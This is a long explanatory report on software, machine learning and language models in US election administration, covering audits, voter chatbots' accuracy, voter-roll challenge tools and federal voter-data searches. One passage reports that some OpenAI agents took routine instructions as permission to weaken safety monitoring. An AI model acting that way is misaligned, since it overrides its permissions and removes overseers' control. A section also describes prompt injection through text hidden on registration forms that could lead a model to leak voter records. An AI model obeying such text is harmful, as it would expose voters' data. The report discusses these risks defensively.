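The audit also covers only the ballots that officials accepted. Suppose a state wrongly removes 5,000 eligible voters, of whom 3,500 would have voted for candidate B and 1,500 for candidate A. If A then wins by 1,000 votes, the removals changed the outcome, but a perfect hand count would still confirm A's victory. Ballots in rejected envelopes are also missing from the audit. An audit of the count in Maricopa County could not have shown whether any of the 7,220 ballots rejected there over signatures in 2024 came from the right voter.

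Definitions of software independence differ on whether they cover software that checks eligibility, such as registration systems and electronic poll books. Jamroga and colleagues leave it out. Rivest argued that an electronic poll book that keeps no paper record is not software-independent, because nobody can check how many people voted. Under either view, an office needs separate checks on its list maintenance and signature decisions, such as reviews of random samples of flagged voters and envelopes.

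### Rereading ballot images

Many scanners save a picture of each ballot, and a second program can interpret those pictures again. If that program were a trained classifier, it could read every contest on every ballot in the time people need to check a small sample of one contest.

Image audits have found problems. Maryland has used software from a different company to recount its ballots from images. *UnclearBallot*, by Bernhard, Kandula and colleagues, reports that this process uncovered nearly 2,000 ballots missing from the audit records in 2016. Image audits also exposed a fault in a high-speed scanner that made some ballots stick together and go through two at a time.

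Software creates ballot images, so an audit that relies on them still trusts software. Bernhard and colleagues showed that malicious software could alter ballot images so convincingly that two of the researchers found no sign of it in a sample of 1,000. Neither people nor a better classifier can recover the original vote from a convincingly altered image, but anyone holding the paper ballot could see the difference.

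Appel and Stark compare trusting ballot images to "asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty". They also say some vendors are wrong to claim that images reduce the number of paper ballots an audit needs. An audit that relies on images has to allow for errors in making the images as well as in reading them, so it needs at least as many paper ballots as an audit that compares the paper directly with the machine's records.

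Australia's electoral authority scans Senate ballots and turns them into digital preferences, partly by software and partly by hand. Party observers can watch, but they cannot tell whether the computer stored or read each image correctly. According to *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022), the law requires auditors to compare the digital preferences with the ballot papers themselves, so they can also catch scanning errors.

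### Comparing two machine counts

Officials can also scan the paper twice, on different machines, and look for disagreements. This catches random faults and mistakes that affect only one machine, but both machines can make the same mistake. If a voter circles a name and leaves the oval empty, two scanners that measure the oval's darkness will both record a blank. Two classifiers trained on similar images could also misread the same kinds of marks.

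Deliberate fraud is a harder problem, because an attacker who controls both machines can make them misreport the same ballots. *Scan, Shuffle, Rescan* (Jones, Park and colleagues) proposes printing a coded label on each ballot and shuffling the stack between scans. A separate program can use the labels to match the two sets of records, but the second scanner cannot determine a ballot's position in the first scan. As a result, the scanners have almost no chance of misreporting exactly the same ballots unless they misreport every ballot for a candidate, which people can catch by reading a few ballots.

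The method would be most useful in very close races, where ordinary audits become expensive. Using costs from a Rhode Island pilot, Jones and colleagues estimate that the method competes with the best existing audits when the margin is below about 1%. People would handle only tens of ballots, but the machines would do two to three times as much work.

The guarantee depends on the scanners being unable to recognize individual ballots. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for high-resolution scanners, which can pick up the pattern of fibers in the paper. Even under their assumptions, the audit needs the physical ballots and people to read them.

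### Searching the results for anomalies

Juneja describes searches for unusual polling places that use only vote totals, not ballots. Some models compare results with predictions made before the election, and clustering programs pick out polling places whose results differ from the rest. Because there are few confirmed cases of fraud, some researchers train models on invented results, half of them tampered with.

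As with voter lists, most flags are false because real problems are rare. Suppose a state has 5,000 polling places and five have seriously wrong totals. If a program finds four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the other 4,995, it produces about 100 false flags, and only one flag in 26 is right. Juneja suggests checking only places where the model's estimated chance of fraud is above 90%. That would shorten the list, but with so few known cases, it is hard to check whether those estimates are accurate.

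Bolivia's 2019 presidential election shows the damage a mistaken claim of an anomaly can do. Election officials stopped publishing the preliminary count on election night, when President Evo Morales was ahead by less than the ten points he needed to avoid a runoff. When updates resumed the next day, his lead had passed ten points. Observers from the Organization of American States called the change in trend hard to explain, and later presented a late surge in his vote as evidence of manipulation. Morales resigned within three weeks of the election, after mass protests and after the head of the armed forces called on him to go.

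*Do Shifts in Late-Counted Votes Signal Fraud?* (2022), by Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez, reanalyzed the figures. It found that region and the rural location of polling places explained most of the trend, and that errors in method and computer code produced the apparent late surge. It did not settle the observers' other allegations, of forged tally sheets and irregularities in the computer system. The observers had used ordinary statistics, but a machine learning model that ignored which places report late could make the same mistake.

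Anomaly searches are better suited to choosing extra places for people to check the paper records. These checks should be added to a random sample, because an error that moves a few votes in every polling place may not make any total look unusual.

### How many states use risk-limiting audits

As of August 2026, seven states required risk-limiting audits, according to MIT Election Lab. Six more had run pilots, and three let state or local officials decide whether to conduct one, bringing the total to 16. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* also lists 16 states that conduct them. Governing magazine counted six states with a legal requirement in mid-2026, so the exact number depends on how one reads the state laws.

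Most other states recount a fixed share of machines, precincts or ballots. Thirty-six states require this kind of audit. It can reveal faulty equipment, but a fixed share may be far too small for a close race and needlessly large for a landslide. There is no national standard, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025).

The number of states using these audits is still changing. Texas scheduled a risk-limiting audit of a statewide contest for November 19–20, 2026, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026). Georgia audited two contests instead of the usual one after its May 2026 primary. A Georgia law also banned using QR codes on ballots for official counts after July 1.

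There is no well-documented case of an American vote-count audit that relied on machine learning. The closest example is the Washington State Auditor's software-assisted review of signature decisions from 2020, which examined envelopes, not votes.

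## Language models in election offices

Language models produce text, whereas the software that matches records, compares signatures and reads ballots produces scores and flags. Election officials who use AI mostly use it for drafts and graphics. A mistake in a draft does little harm if somebody catches it, but the risk grows when a model reads registration forms, answers voters directly or can change records.

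### What offices have tried

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026), a guide from March, describes five uses.

| Task | What the model produced | What staff found |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | A year of draft posts | Some were too formal or used the wrong terms |
| Poll-worker schedules | Shift assignments | The first attempt needed more detailed instructions |
| Turnout forecasts | A method, then predictions | Testing on past elections helped |
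| Meeting minutes | Transcripts, summaries and lists of motions | One transcript had inappropriate words that nobody had said, and others misheard election terms or confused speakers |
| Poll-worker training | A module for each job, with quiz questions | Someone had to check it against local practice |

For the forecasts, staff calculated what share of early voters had voted on each day of five past primaries. They had the model predict days whose results they already knew, and adjusted the method to fit. During a later primary, they could forecast early turnout from the first day's figure. If 8% of early voters usually vote on the first day and 1,200 people vote that day, the forecast is 15,000 early voters. But if the share has varied from 6% to 10%, the total could be from 12,000 to 20,000. Adjusting a method to fit five elections also makes it look more accurate than it will be in a sixth,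 so it would be safer to adjust it on four and test it on the fifth.

The Commission advises offices to start with low-risk work such as internal memos, not legal determinations or mission-critical processes. A person should review every output. Prompts should not include security plans, unpublished material, or personal information such as registration records and Social Security numbers.

The scheduling example fits awkwardly with the ban on personal data. A spreadsheet of where poll workers want to serve and which of them can't work together is sensitive even without Social Security numbers. An office could replace the names with numbers and keep the key on its own computer, but the guide doesn't discuss this.

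All five examples come from offices that the Commission considers successful, and the Commission gives no error rates or hours saved. The examples are good evidence that these uses are practical, but they do not show how much the uses help.

### The case for small offices

Small offices may have the most to gain from AI. Declare News' *AI* describes an Arizona State University project that helps election offices use AI to make up for staff shortages, and compares the technology to a "really smart intern". The AI & Elections Clinic has invited offices to join pilots on training poll workers and writing AI policies.

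Suppose a clerk with one assistant needs separate instructions for greeters, poll-book workers and scanner operators. A model can draft all three from the county manual in minutes. The clerk knows the procedures well, so she can correct the drafts much faster than she could write them.

A language model saves time only if checking its output is quicker than doing the work. Staff can easily check that a schedule assigns workers from both parties to every polling place. But checking a summary of a new election law means reading the law, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save. Small offices are also less likely to have a lawyer or a second person to review the result.

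Banning AI would not necessarily make an election office safer. *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), by CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches officials about AI, warns that employees may use their own unsecured tools if the office doesn't provide a secure one. It recommends using government or corporate accounts, which generally have stronger privacy terms than consumer accounts, and choosing settings that stop the provider from keeping data. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it. CivAI notes that hackers have breached OpenAI and that a court has ordered data retention.

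### When a model reads registration forms

Election offices can now buy products that read registration forms or check eligibility across several sets of records. CivAI reports that most of these products use traditional machine learning, but some use agents, which are models that use other software to carry out a series of steps.

Even a very accurate language model will make many mistakes when it extracts text from a large batch of scanned forms. If it reads each field correctly 99.5% of the time and a form has 12 fields, about 6% of forms will contain an error, or nearly 1,200 out of 20,000. A wrong digit in a birth date can cause a failed match, and the voter may get a letter about a mistake she didn't make. A clerk who sees the scanned form beside the extracted text would catch many of these errors, given enough time to compare them.

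A form can also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The office's request and the words on the form both reach the model as text, so if someone has hidden a sentence in the margin telling the model to send out voter information, the model may follow it instead of copying it.

Developers train models to resist instructions hidden in the documents they process. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that an earlier edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranked untrusted text below instructions from the company, developers and users. A model that always followed that ranking would treat a sentence hidden in a form as part of the form. Training makes this behavior more likely but cannot guarantee it.

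The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the model can access and do. If the model can only fill in fields on a clerk's screen, the likely result is one bad entry. If it can search the voter database and send email, it could leak thousands of records. If it can edit the database, it could change registrations before anyone notices.

Ordinary office software can have similar weaknesses. CivAI cites a flaw that Microsoft found in 2025 in its AI assistant, Copilot. An attacker could have obtained sensitive data by emailing the account's owner, even if the owner did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. CivAI describes no successful injection against an election office and gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how likely an attack is. But offices have to accept forms and emails from strangers, so they can't avoid the risk by reading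 only trusted documents.

### How accurately chatbots answer voters

A clerk can correct a bad draft, but a voter who asks a chatbot about a deadline usually has nobody to check the answer. The most detailed recent test is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search available. Analysts compared the 1,800 answers with information from official sources.

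| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |

In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Most of the gap came from omissions, such as a missing deadline or an incomplete list of accepted identification. Outdated or inaccurate answers were also more common in Spanish (18%) than in English (12%).

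Some errors could cause people to lose their votes. Every model except Gemini gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline for curing a signature, five business days after the election instead of five calendar days. In November 2026, a voter who relied on that answer could have called two days after the real deadline. Some answers wrongly suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, which is a crime in some states. Others repeated a rule Minnesota had dropped in 2024, which required the witness to an absentee ballot to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary.

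The same model could be right or wrong depending on the wording of the question. Utah asks mail voters for four identification digits but can still verify a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. An office that tests a chatbot only with narrow questions would therefore overestimate how well it performs.

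The models did better with false claims about elections, refuting them in response to 91% of the leading questions in English and 89% in Spanish. They did worse on subjects that fact-checkers had covered less.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the scores do not estimate accuracy nationwide. They asked each question only once per model and language. They tested five of the models through APIs rather than the apps voters use. They tested Meta's model by hand, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

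Other tests have produced very different error rates. *AI and Elections*, from the election nonprofit States United, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in the fall of 2025, but none in 402 answers early in 2026. However, the second round covered three states instead of six, and at least 79 of the answers were bare lists of links, which contain little that could be wrong. ChatGPT also left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about races for governor.

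*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. A long answer about candidates has more chances to be wrong than an answer about one deadline because it contains more claims. An election office could not predict from these rates how its own chatbot will perform.

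Chatbots can make mistakes when a question leaves out a necessary detail. West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, gave ABC News the example of a voter who asks about Harrison County without naming the state (*Should you ask AI about voting?*, 2026). Warner said seven other states have a Harrison County. A well-designed chatbot would ask which state the voter means.

### Chatbots that use official information

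An office can limit its chatbot to approved information. VIOLETS, a voter chatbot from the University of Maryland, uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and the model writes an answer from them. The university plans to test whether the chatbot increases voters' knowledge and trust.

Looking up sources seems to help. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the uncited answers in Spanish were. But a model that looks up sources can also find an old page the office forgot to remove. Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies voting information to AI companies, argues in *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) that reliable answers depend on the data behind them. The nonprofit has an interest in that conclusion, but the outdated answers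 about Arizona and Minnesota support it.

*AI Voter Help Hub* (Chatfield, 2026) describes how Marion County, Indiana, has explored using AI chat to support call-center staff and seasonal workers. If staff read each answer before passing it on, they can catch mistakes that a voter would miss. Seasonal workers may not know the rules well enough to do this, so the chatbot should show the official source beside each answer.

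### What AI companies allow

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits election interference, efforts to discourage voting, and mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use OpenAI's products for planning, translation and everyday writing. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) bars people from using the company's model, Claude, to commit voter fraud, interfere with voting systems or spread misleading information about voting.

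OpenAI and Anthropic both use data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit. By October 20, OpenAI had added this data to ChatGPT's answers in the United States, so tests from June may understate how well ChatGPT did during the midterms. Anthropic planned a banner that sends users to TurboVote, Democracy Works' service for voters.

Other companies had published less by June. Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Meta's election statement did not mention safeguards for its Meta AI chatbot and that xAI had no clear election policy.

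A high score on a company's own policy test does not show that a model's answers are accurate. Anthropic tested whether Claude refused the right requests, using 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 99.8% of the time. When de la Fuente and colleagues tested whether the same model got election rules right, it gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of their English questions.

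The companies' election policies mainly address campaigns and people who try to deceive voters. Neither OpenAI's statement nor Anthropic's explains what a model should do when an election official asks it which registrations to cancel. OpenAI does support a bill that would require the Election Assistance Commission to issue voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices.

### What alignment requires in an election office

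Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, including in situations that its instructions don't cover. In an election office, the law limits what staff may ask a model to do. Suppose a supervisor tells a model to cancel the registrations of everyone who ignored a mover's notice sent that spring. The National Voter Registration Act requires most states to wait through two federal general elections first, so the model should decline and explain the rule.

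OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users, rather than act on their own view of what benefits humanity. This is a sensible limit for election work because voters have not given the model authority to overrule officials. But a model that always obeyed its supervisor would break the law if asked to, so its rules must put election law above the supervisor's requests.

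Officials and courts disagree on some legal questions, such as whether the 90-day limit on systematic removals covers noncitizens. A model should describe the dispute and leave the decision to the office's lawyers, because any confident answer would be invented legal advice.

OpenAI's current rules support this kind of honesty. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organizes them around five values, including honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this means being truthful about what a model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. De la Fuente and colleagues had found in June that models often gave definite answers about rules that were conditional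 or had recently changed, so publishing a rule does not ensure that models follow it.

The model should also treat voters alike. An office could test this by giving it pairs of registration forms that differ only in the applicant's name and counting how often the results differ. Anthropic's published test of even-handedness, on which Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, measures how a model treats political viewpoints, not voters. An office that serves Spanish speakers would also need to compare the model's answers in English and Spanish.

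Refusing partisan targeting is hard because a model can't always recognize it. A request to remind only one party's voters to cure their ballots is plainly partisan. A request to remind voters only in certain neighborhoods could have the same effect, but it might also come from an office trying to reach people whose mail was late. The model should therefore ask for the reason and refer doubtful cases to another official. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an edition the company has since replaced, ruled out using its models for targeted or large-scale exclusion. That principle would cover a partisan purge, but a model can apply it only if it recognizes the purpose of the request.

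Finally, a model should never widen its own permissions, even to finish a task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. An office therefore has to enforce permissions outside the model, with access limits in the database. If the model's account can propose cancelling a voter's registration but cannot carry it out, neither a hidden instruction nor the model's own mistake can remove a voter without a person's approval.

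## How officials and outsiders can misuse these tools

Most of the harm described so far came from honest mistakes, such as trusting old records or using untested rules. The same software can also help someone who wants to keep particular people from voting or make a fair election look corrupt. Tampering with ballots through a compromised printer takes technical skill, but an official who controls a program's settings can misuse it without breaking into anything.

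It is often hard to tell misuse from error by looking at the results. The Wisconsin movers list wrongly flagged minority voters at a higher rate, but nobody found signs that anyone had targeted them. A lopsided list is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of intent. Better evidence comes from what officials knew and when, such as whether they chose a setting after seeing whom it would affect, or carried on after their own staff warned that the results were wrong. Officials who ignore such a warning can no longer call the false flags an accident, even if they sincerely believe they are fighting fraud.

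### Five choices that can favor a party

Whoever runs a search decides which voters to check, which data to compare them with, where to set the threshold, when to release the results and who has to prove what. Any of these choices can favor a party, even if the program treats every record identically.

Suppose two counties, North and South, each have 500,000 eligible voters. North votes 60% for party A, and South votes 60% for party B. The program normally flags 1% of eligible voters by mistake. Of those flagged by mistake, 40% fail to correct the error in time and lose their registrations. Of the people removed, 70% would have voted.

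| What the official does | False flags in North | False flags in South | Net votes gained by party A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Searches both counties the same way | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Searches both, with outdated records that triple the false flags in South | 5,000 | 15,000 | 560 |
| Searches only South | 0 | 5,000 | 280 |
| Searches only South, at a threshold that triples the false flags | 0 | 15,000 | 840 |
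| Does the same so late that 80% cannot clear their names | 0 | 15,000 | 1,680 |
| Does the same, but must prove a voter ineligible before removal | 0 | 15,000 | 0 |

Even the largest gain, 1,680 votes out of 700,000, would change the result only in a race decided by less than a quarter of a percentage point. As in India, the burden of proof matters most. If officials bear it, nobody would lose their registration because of the other four choices, although the official could still publish a list of 15,000 suspicious names.

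Each choice can also have an innocent explanation. South may have the older roll, or its records may have arrived late. An outsider who sees only the program's code cannot tell whether a choice was innocent, because the code is the same in every row.

### How EagleAI turns public records into challenges

Most states let private individuals challenge a registered voter's eligibility. Groves (2026) reports in *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* that Georgia passed a law in 2021 letting one person challenge an unlimited number of voters, and that conservative activists then filed thousands of challenges.

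Rick Richards, a retired doctor from Augusta, Georgia, built EagleAI to produce such challenges. The Election Integrity Network backed the project. The network's leader, the lawyer Cleta Mitchell, helped Donald Trump try to overturn the 2020 result. The Brennan Center's *Four New Initiatives Driving Mass Voter Challenges* (2024) describes EagleAI and three other such tools.

EagleAI compares the voter roll with sources such as obituaries, land-use codes, business addresses and prison data. It flags apparent problems, and a user can then prepare a challenge form in a few clicks. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), a demonstration showed that the program can store finished forms for activists to file on the last possible day, which leaves officials very little time to check them.

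EagleAI's makers have advertised "the use of AI" and "multi-tiered algorithms", but comparing names and addresses with public records does not require machine learning. Without a published description of the tool's method, "record matching" is the safer term.

The main weakness is the data. Groves reports that Richards's newer program, which uses similar sources, lacks driver's license numbers, Social Security numbers and full birth dates. If Georgia had 600 registered voters named James Smith, with birth years spread evenly over 60 years, an obituary for a James Smith born in 1955 could refer to any of ten voters, at least nine of whom would be the wrong person. With the full birth date, the chance that any of the other nine also matched would be only about 2%. An activist working from a public list lacks that date, which an election office usually has.

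As in Wisconsin, even a correct match can mislead. For example, a student may forward her mail to college but still vote lawfully from her parents' house.

Challenges to voter registrations take much less time to file than to check. If an activist spends two minutes on each form and a clerk spends 20 minutes checking it, 10,000 challenges take the activist about 330 hours and the clerk about 3,300, more than a year and a half of full-time work. 404 Media's *Inside the Plan to Use AI to Purge Voter Rolls* reports that Jason Frazier, a Georgia activist who partly inspired EagleAI, challenged nearly 10,000 voters by himself.

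Groves cites a Brennan Center count of more than 185,000 challenges to voter registrations nationwide in 2024, nearly half of them in Georgia. Very few removed anyone from the rolls. County boards often dismissed challenges based on EagleAI because the data were inaccurate or the challengers could not explain them. So far the challenges have mainly created extra work for election offices and trouble for voters who had to defend their registrations.

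Mass challenges also test the federal 90-day ban on systematic removals. Documented's *Organized Mass Voter Challenges* reports that activists knew about the 2024 deadline and spent months training people to file challenges that summer. A county could argue, as officials in Arizona and Ohio have, that each removal is an individual decision.

### What ELLY got wrong

Richards now promotes two successors. ELLY (short for The Elector List) is for counties and citizens, and Psephos is for state officials. He says ELLY draws on more than 20 sources. In July 2026, Groves reported that Anne Dover, the elections director of Cherokee County, Georgia, had tested ELLY by comparing it with official voting records.

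Dover found that ELLY had flagged her spouse as possibly voting twice in one election. It had also marked a county election board member's wife, who is alive, as possibly dead. Dover then checked a list of 50 voters whom ELLY had flagged for living at nonresidential addresses, and told the state board that the list was also wrong. She described ELLY's voting history data as "consistently incorrect".

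These are one official's checks in one county, so they do not give an overall error rate. But they cover three different kinds of flag, and Dover could disprove the flags with records that any county office holds. Dover also worried that "overzealous people" would report someone for voting twice because of bad data, turning a simple data error into an accusation of a crime.

Richards accepts that ELLY produces false flags. He told Groves that it "surfaces discrepancies" and does not "look for fraud, allege fraud, or claim to prove it", and that officials must decide what to do with the results. He presents it as "No politics, just data". Some flags probably point to real errors. For example, some people have registered at a post office box, which Georgia does not allow. But the usual remedy is to correct the address, and the voter may still be eligible.

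Richards's advice to activists fits poorly with this description of ELLY as a neutral aid. In a March 2026 presentation, quoted in a letter from the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a voting rights group, he said activists would no longer need to file challenges with officials he called "the friendlies" and could instead bring them a spreadsheet of about 50 cases with "some coffee and donuts". He wanted formal challenges only where officials failed to act on the data.

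A formal challenge goes before a county board that can reject it, but a spreadsheet handed over informally can lead to the same removal with fewer people watching. ABC News' *In Georgia, conservatives seek to have voters removed from rolls* described efforts in 2024, before ELLY, to have counties remove voters without official challenges.

### How Georgia board staff promoted the tool

Georgia's State Election Board makes rules for county election offices and investigates complaints. Richards was the guest speaker at its November 2024 meeting, according to the board's transcript, *State Election Board Meeting* (2024). In June 2026 he asked the board to require counties to use ELLY.

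The board did not do so. One Republican member, Janice Johnston, wanted a pilot in five to ten counties and pushed for a vote on linking ELLY to the board's website. Democracy Docket's *Georgia election board hears pitch from anti-voting activist* (2026) reports that the chairman, John Fervier, refused because the board had heard only one side.

That same month, Larry Duckworth, an investigator for the board, sent election officials in Chatham County spreadsheets of about 220 registrations that ELLY had flagged and wrote, "PLEASE INVESTIGATE ALL." In late July, Frazier, who by then was also a board investigator, presented ELLY at a Chatham County election board meeting, according to the Campaign Legal Center. The county wrote to flagged voters and was due to decide in August whether to remove those who did not reply.

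The same kind of list that county boards had often rejected when activists submitted it now came from a state investigator. The data had not improved, but a county official would find it much harder to ignore a request from a board that can impose sanctions. Sending the letters also moved the burden of proof to the voters.

The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, argues that all this broke Georgia law, but no court has ruled on its reading. The secretary of state, not the board, handles list maintenance. A 2023 law also makes it a felony for county election workers to accept donated services for their work, with an exception for items of small value. Richards offers ELLY to counties free, whereas EagleAI was going to charge Columbia County $2,000 a year under a contract the county never signed.

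Georgia also has a better source of flags. Its elections director, Blake Evans, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that EagleAI would add nothing to the death records, duplicate checks and government data on people who have moved that the state already uses. Richards says "nobody really knows" what ERIC does. He is right that ERIC's lists are secret, but their secrecy does not make ELLY's lists more accurate.

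### The FBI's review of Fulton County signatures

In January 2026 the FBI seized about 700 boxes of 2020 election material from Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. The boxes held about 150,000 mail ballots, roughly 116,000 of them for Joe Biden. Donald Trump lost the state by 11,779 votes and has claimed for years, without evidence, that fraud caused his defeat.

State officials had already examined the main allegations. NPR (2026) compared the five defects listed in the FBI's affidavit with state investigators' files and found that only one was partly substantiated, the claim that workers had scanned some batches of ballots twice during a recount. The investigators concluded that the problems they found did not affect the accuracy of the result.

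In July, ProPublica reported that the FBI had explored using AI to judge the signatures on tens of thousands of the envelopes. Staff had considered commercial products such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Specialists in signature matching said general-purpose AI was unlikely to be accurate enough.

Internal messages suggested that the FBI would compare the signature on each envelope with one signature from the voter's registration form. A source said the analysis could also include driver's license signatures. Certified examiners and bank systems typically compare several signatures.

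The threshold would matter just as much. An FBI technology specialist told ProPublica that "it's up to the builder of the system to define the guidelines". Suppose the FBI had envelopes for all 150,000 ballots and chose a threshold that wrongly flagged 8% of genuine signatures. Even if every signature were genuine, it would produce a list of 12,000 suspicious envelopes, more than Trump's losing margin. Some laboratory tests of signature software have produced error rates this high.

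Nobody could connect those envelopes to votes for Biden, since workers had separated the ballots from them. The review also cannot remove votes from the 2020 count, and it matters little for current elections in Georgia, which replaced signature matching with identification numbers in 2021. The larger risks are that investigators would question innocent voters and that officials would announce the flags as proof of fraud. Some FBI staff tried to reduce these risks by stressing the method's limits, but ProPublica's source said leaders kept pushing.

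David Gerber of Parascript, which sells signature-matching software, views the technology more favorably but still recommends that trained people review about 10% of cases. He says good technology doesn't help if "bad people" run "a bad process".

### What has happened since July

It is not publicly known whether the FBI ever ran the signature review. ProPublica found that staff were still discussing it in late June, and no results have appeared.

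The wider investigation has continued. The FBI assigned 260 analysts about 708 record checks each, or about 184,000 in total, with a deadline of July 17, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia's 2020 election* (2026). The memo does not describe the checks, but the total is close to the 175,000 voters on a spreadsheet that, according to ProPublica, analysts were comparing with a commercial database, partly to see who was still alive. Like any such search, this one can confuse people who share a common name.

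A federal judge ruled in May that the Justice Department could keep the 2020 ballots seized from Fulton County (Brumback, 2026, *Justice Department can keep 2020 ballots seized from Fulton County*). In July a judge blocked a subpoena for information about election workers, and the government appealed (Mock, 2026, *Trump's FBI is still probing Fulton County's 2020 election results*).

In November, federal authorities interviewed Richard Barron, who ran Fulton County's elections in 2020. He called the meeting "cordial" and said prosecutors wanted to see him again (Groves, 2026, *Federal authorities interview ex-Fulton elections director Richard Barron*). On November 24, a judge ordered the county to give the State Election Board a digital copy of the seized ballots and records, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). The board had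 sought some of these records for more than two years, and the order meant that it, too, could run its own software on them.

### The Justice Department's demands for voter rolls

A national search for ineligible voters requires the states' voter rolls. The Justice Department demanded complete, unredacted rolls, including driver's license and Social Security numbers, from 49 states and the District of Columbia, and at least 18 states complied. The department passed those states' data to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ran it through SAVE.

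Rivas (2026) reports in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade* that participating states agreed to remove the voters whom the Justice Department flagged and send back a "clean" roll within 45 days. Under these agreements, the department would choose the data and produce the flags, and the states would have little time to question them. One federal office would then make most of the five choices for millions of voters at once.

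Starting in September 2025, the Justice Department sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for their voter rolls. By mid-October 2026, judges had issued final rulings in 26 of the cases and thrown out the vast majority, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). One state had settled and four cases were undecided.

The department gave two main legal reasons. In the first seven suits, it said it needed the rolls to check that states were following federal election laws. Judges dismissed all seven, finding that the laws require states to keep accurate rolls but give the federal government only limited power to enforce that requirement.

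The next 19 suits relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which requires states to preserve election records. Congress wrote that part to help federal investigators find out whether officials were keeping Black citizens from voting. The department argued that it could use the law to curb voting by noncitizens. Judges replied that the law covers registration documents, not the rolls that states compile from them, and that the department had not properly explained why it needed the rolls.

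Some judges also doubted the department's motives. Cathy Bissoon, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, wrote that officials' public statements showed a plan for a national voter database "for potential weaponization in future elections". Democratic presidents had appointed 14 of the 26 judges, including Bissoon, and Republican presidents had appointed the other 12, including eight appointed by Trump. The judges' politics therefore don't easily explain the department's losses.

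An appeals court rejected the demand for Michigan's roll in June, and Harding (2026) notes in *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls* that the case could reach the Supreme Court. On October 9, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the entire national policy, including the use of rolls that states had handed over willingly. She found that the policy had already caused citizens to be removed from the rolls. States can still run their own searches through SAVE, which the Supreme Court had allowed them to resume two weeks earlier.

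### Investigations of alleged noncitizen voters

DHS also searched for noncitizens on the voter rolls that states make public, which leave out the most confidential data. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), an agency created to fight drug cartels, terrorism and other cross-border crime, did the work. A midlevel agent proposed the search in 2025, and experienced staff warned that it would produce mismatches and wildly inflated results, according to the ProPublica investigation *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026).

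The agency went ahead, and the searches helped generate tens of thousands of leads. In Minnesota, agents subpoenaed records on about 130 people, but only one case was referred for prosecution. Joe Teirab, a senior federal prosecutor there, called the process "dysfunctional". The Justice Department had barred his office from dropping these cases without higher-level approval, which removed a normal check on weak evidence.

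Fifield's analysis of Justice Department data found that fewer than 150 alleged noncitizen voters were referred for prosecution nationwide between January 2025 and May 2026. Prosecutors charged 41 with illegal voting or other election crimes. Even if there were only 20,000 leads, fewer than one in 130 led to a referral. These figures do not support the claim that the leads were mostly sound, though they do not count every noncitizen who voted, since some cases were still open and others may be hard to prove.

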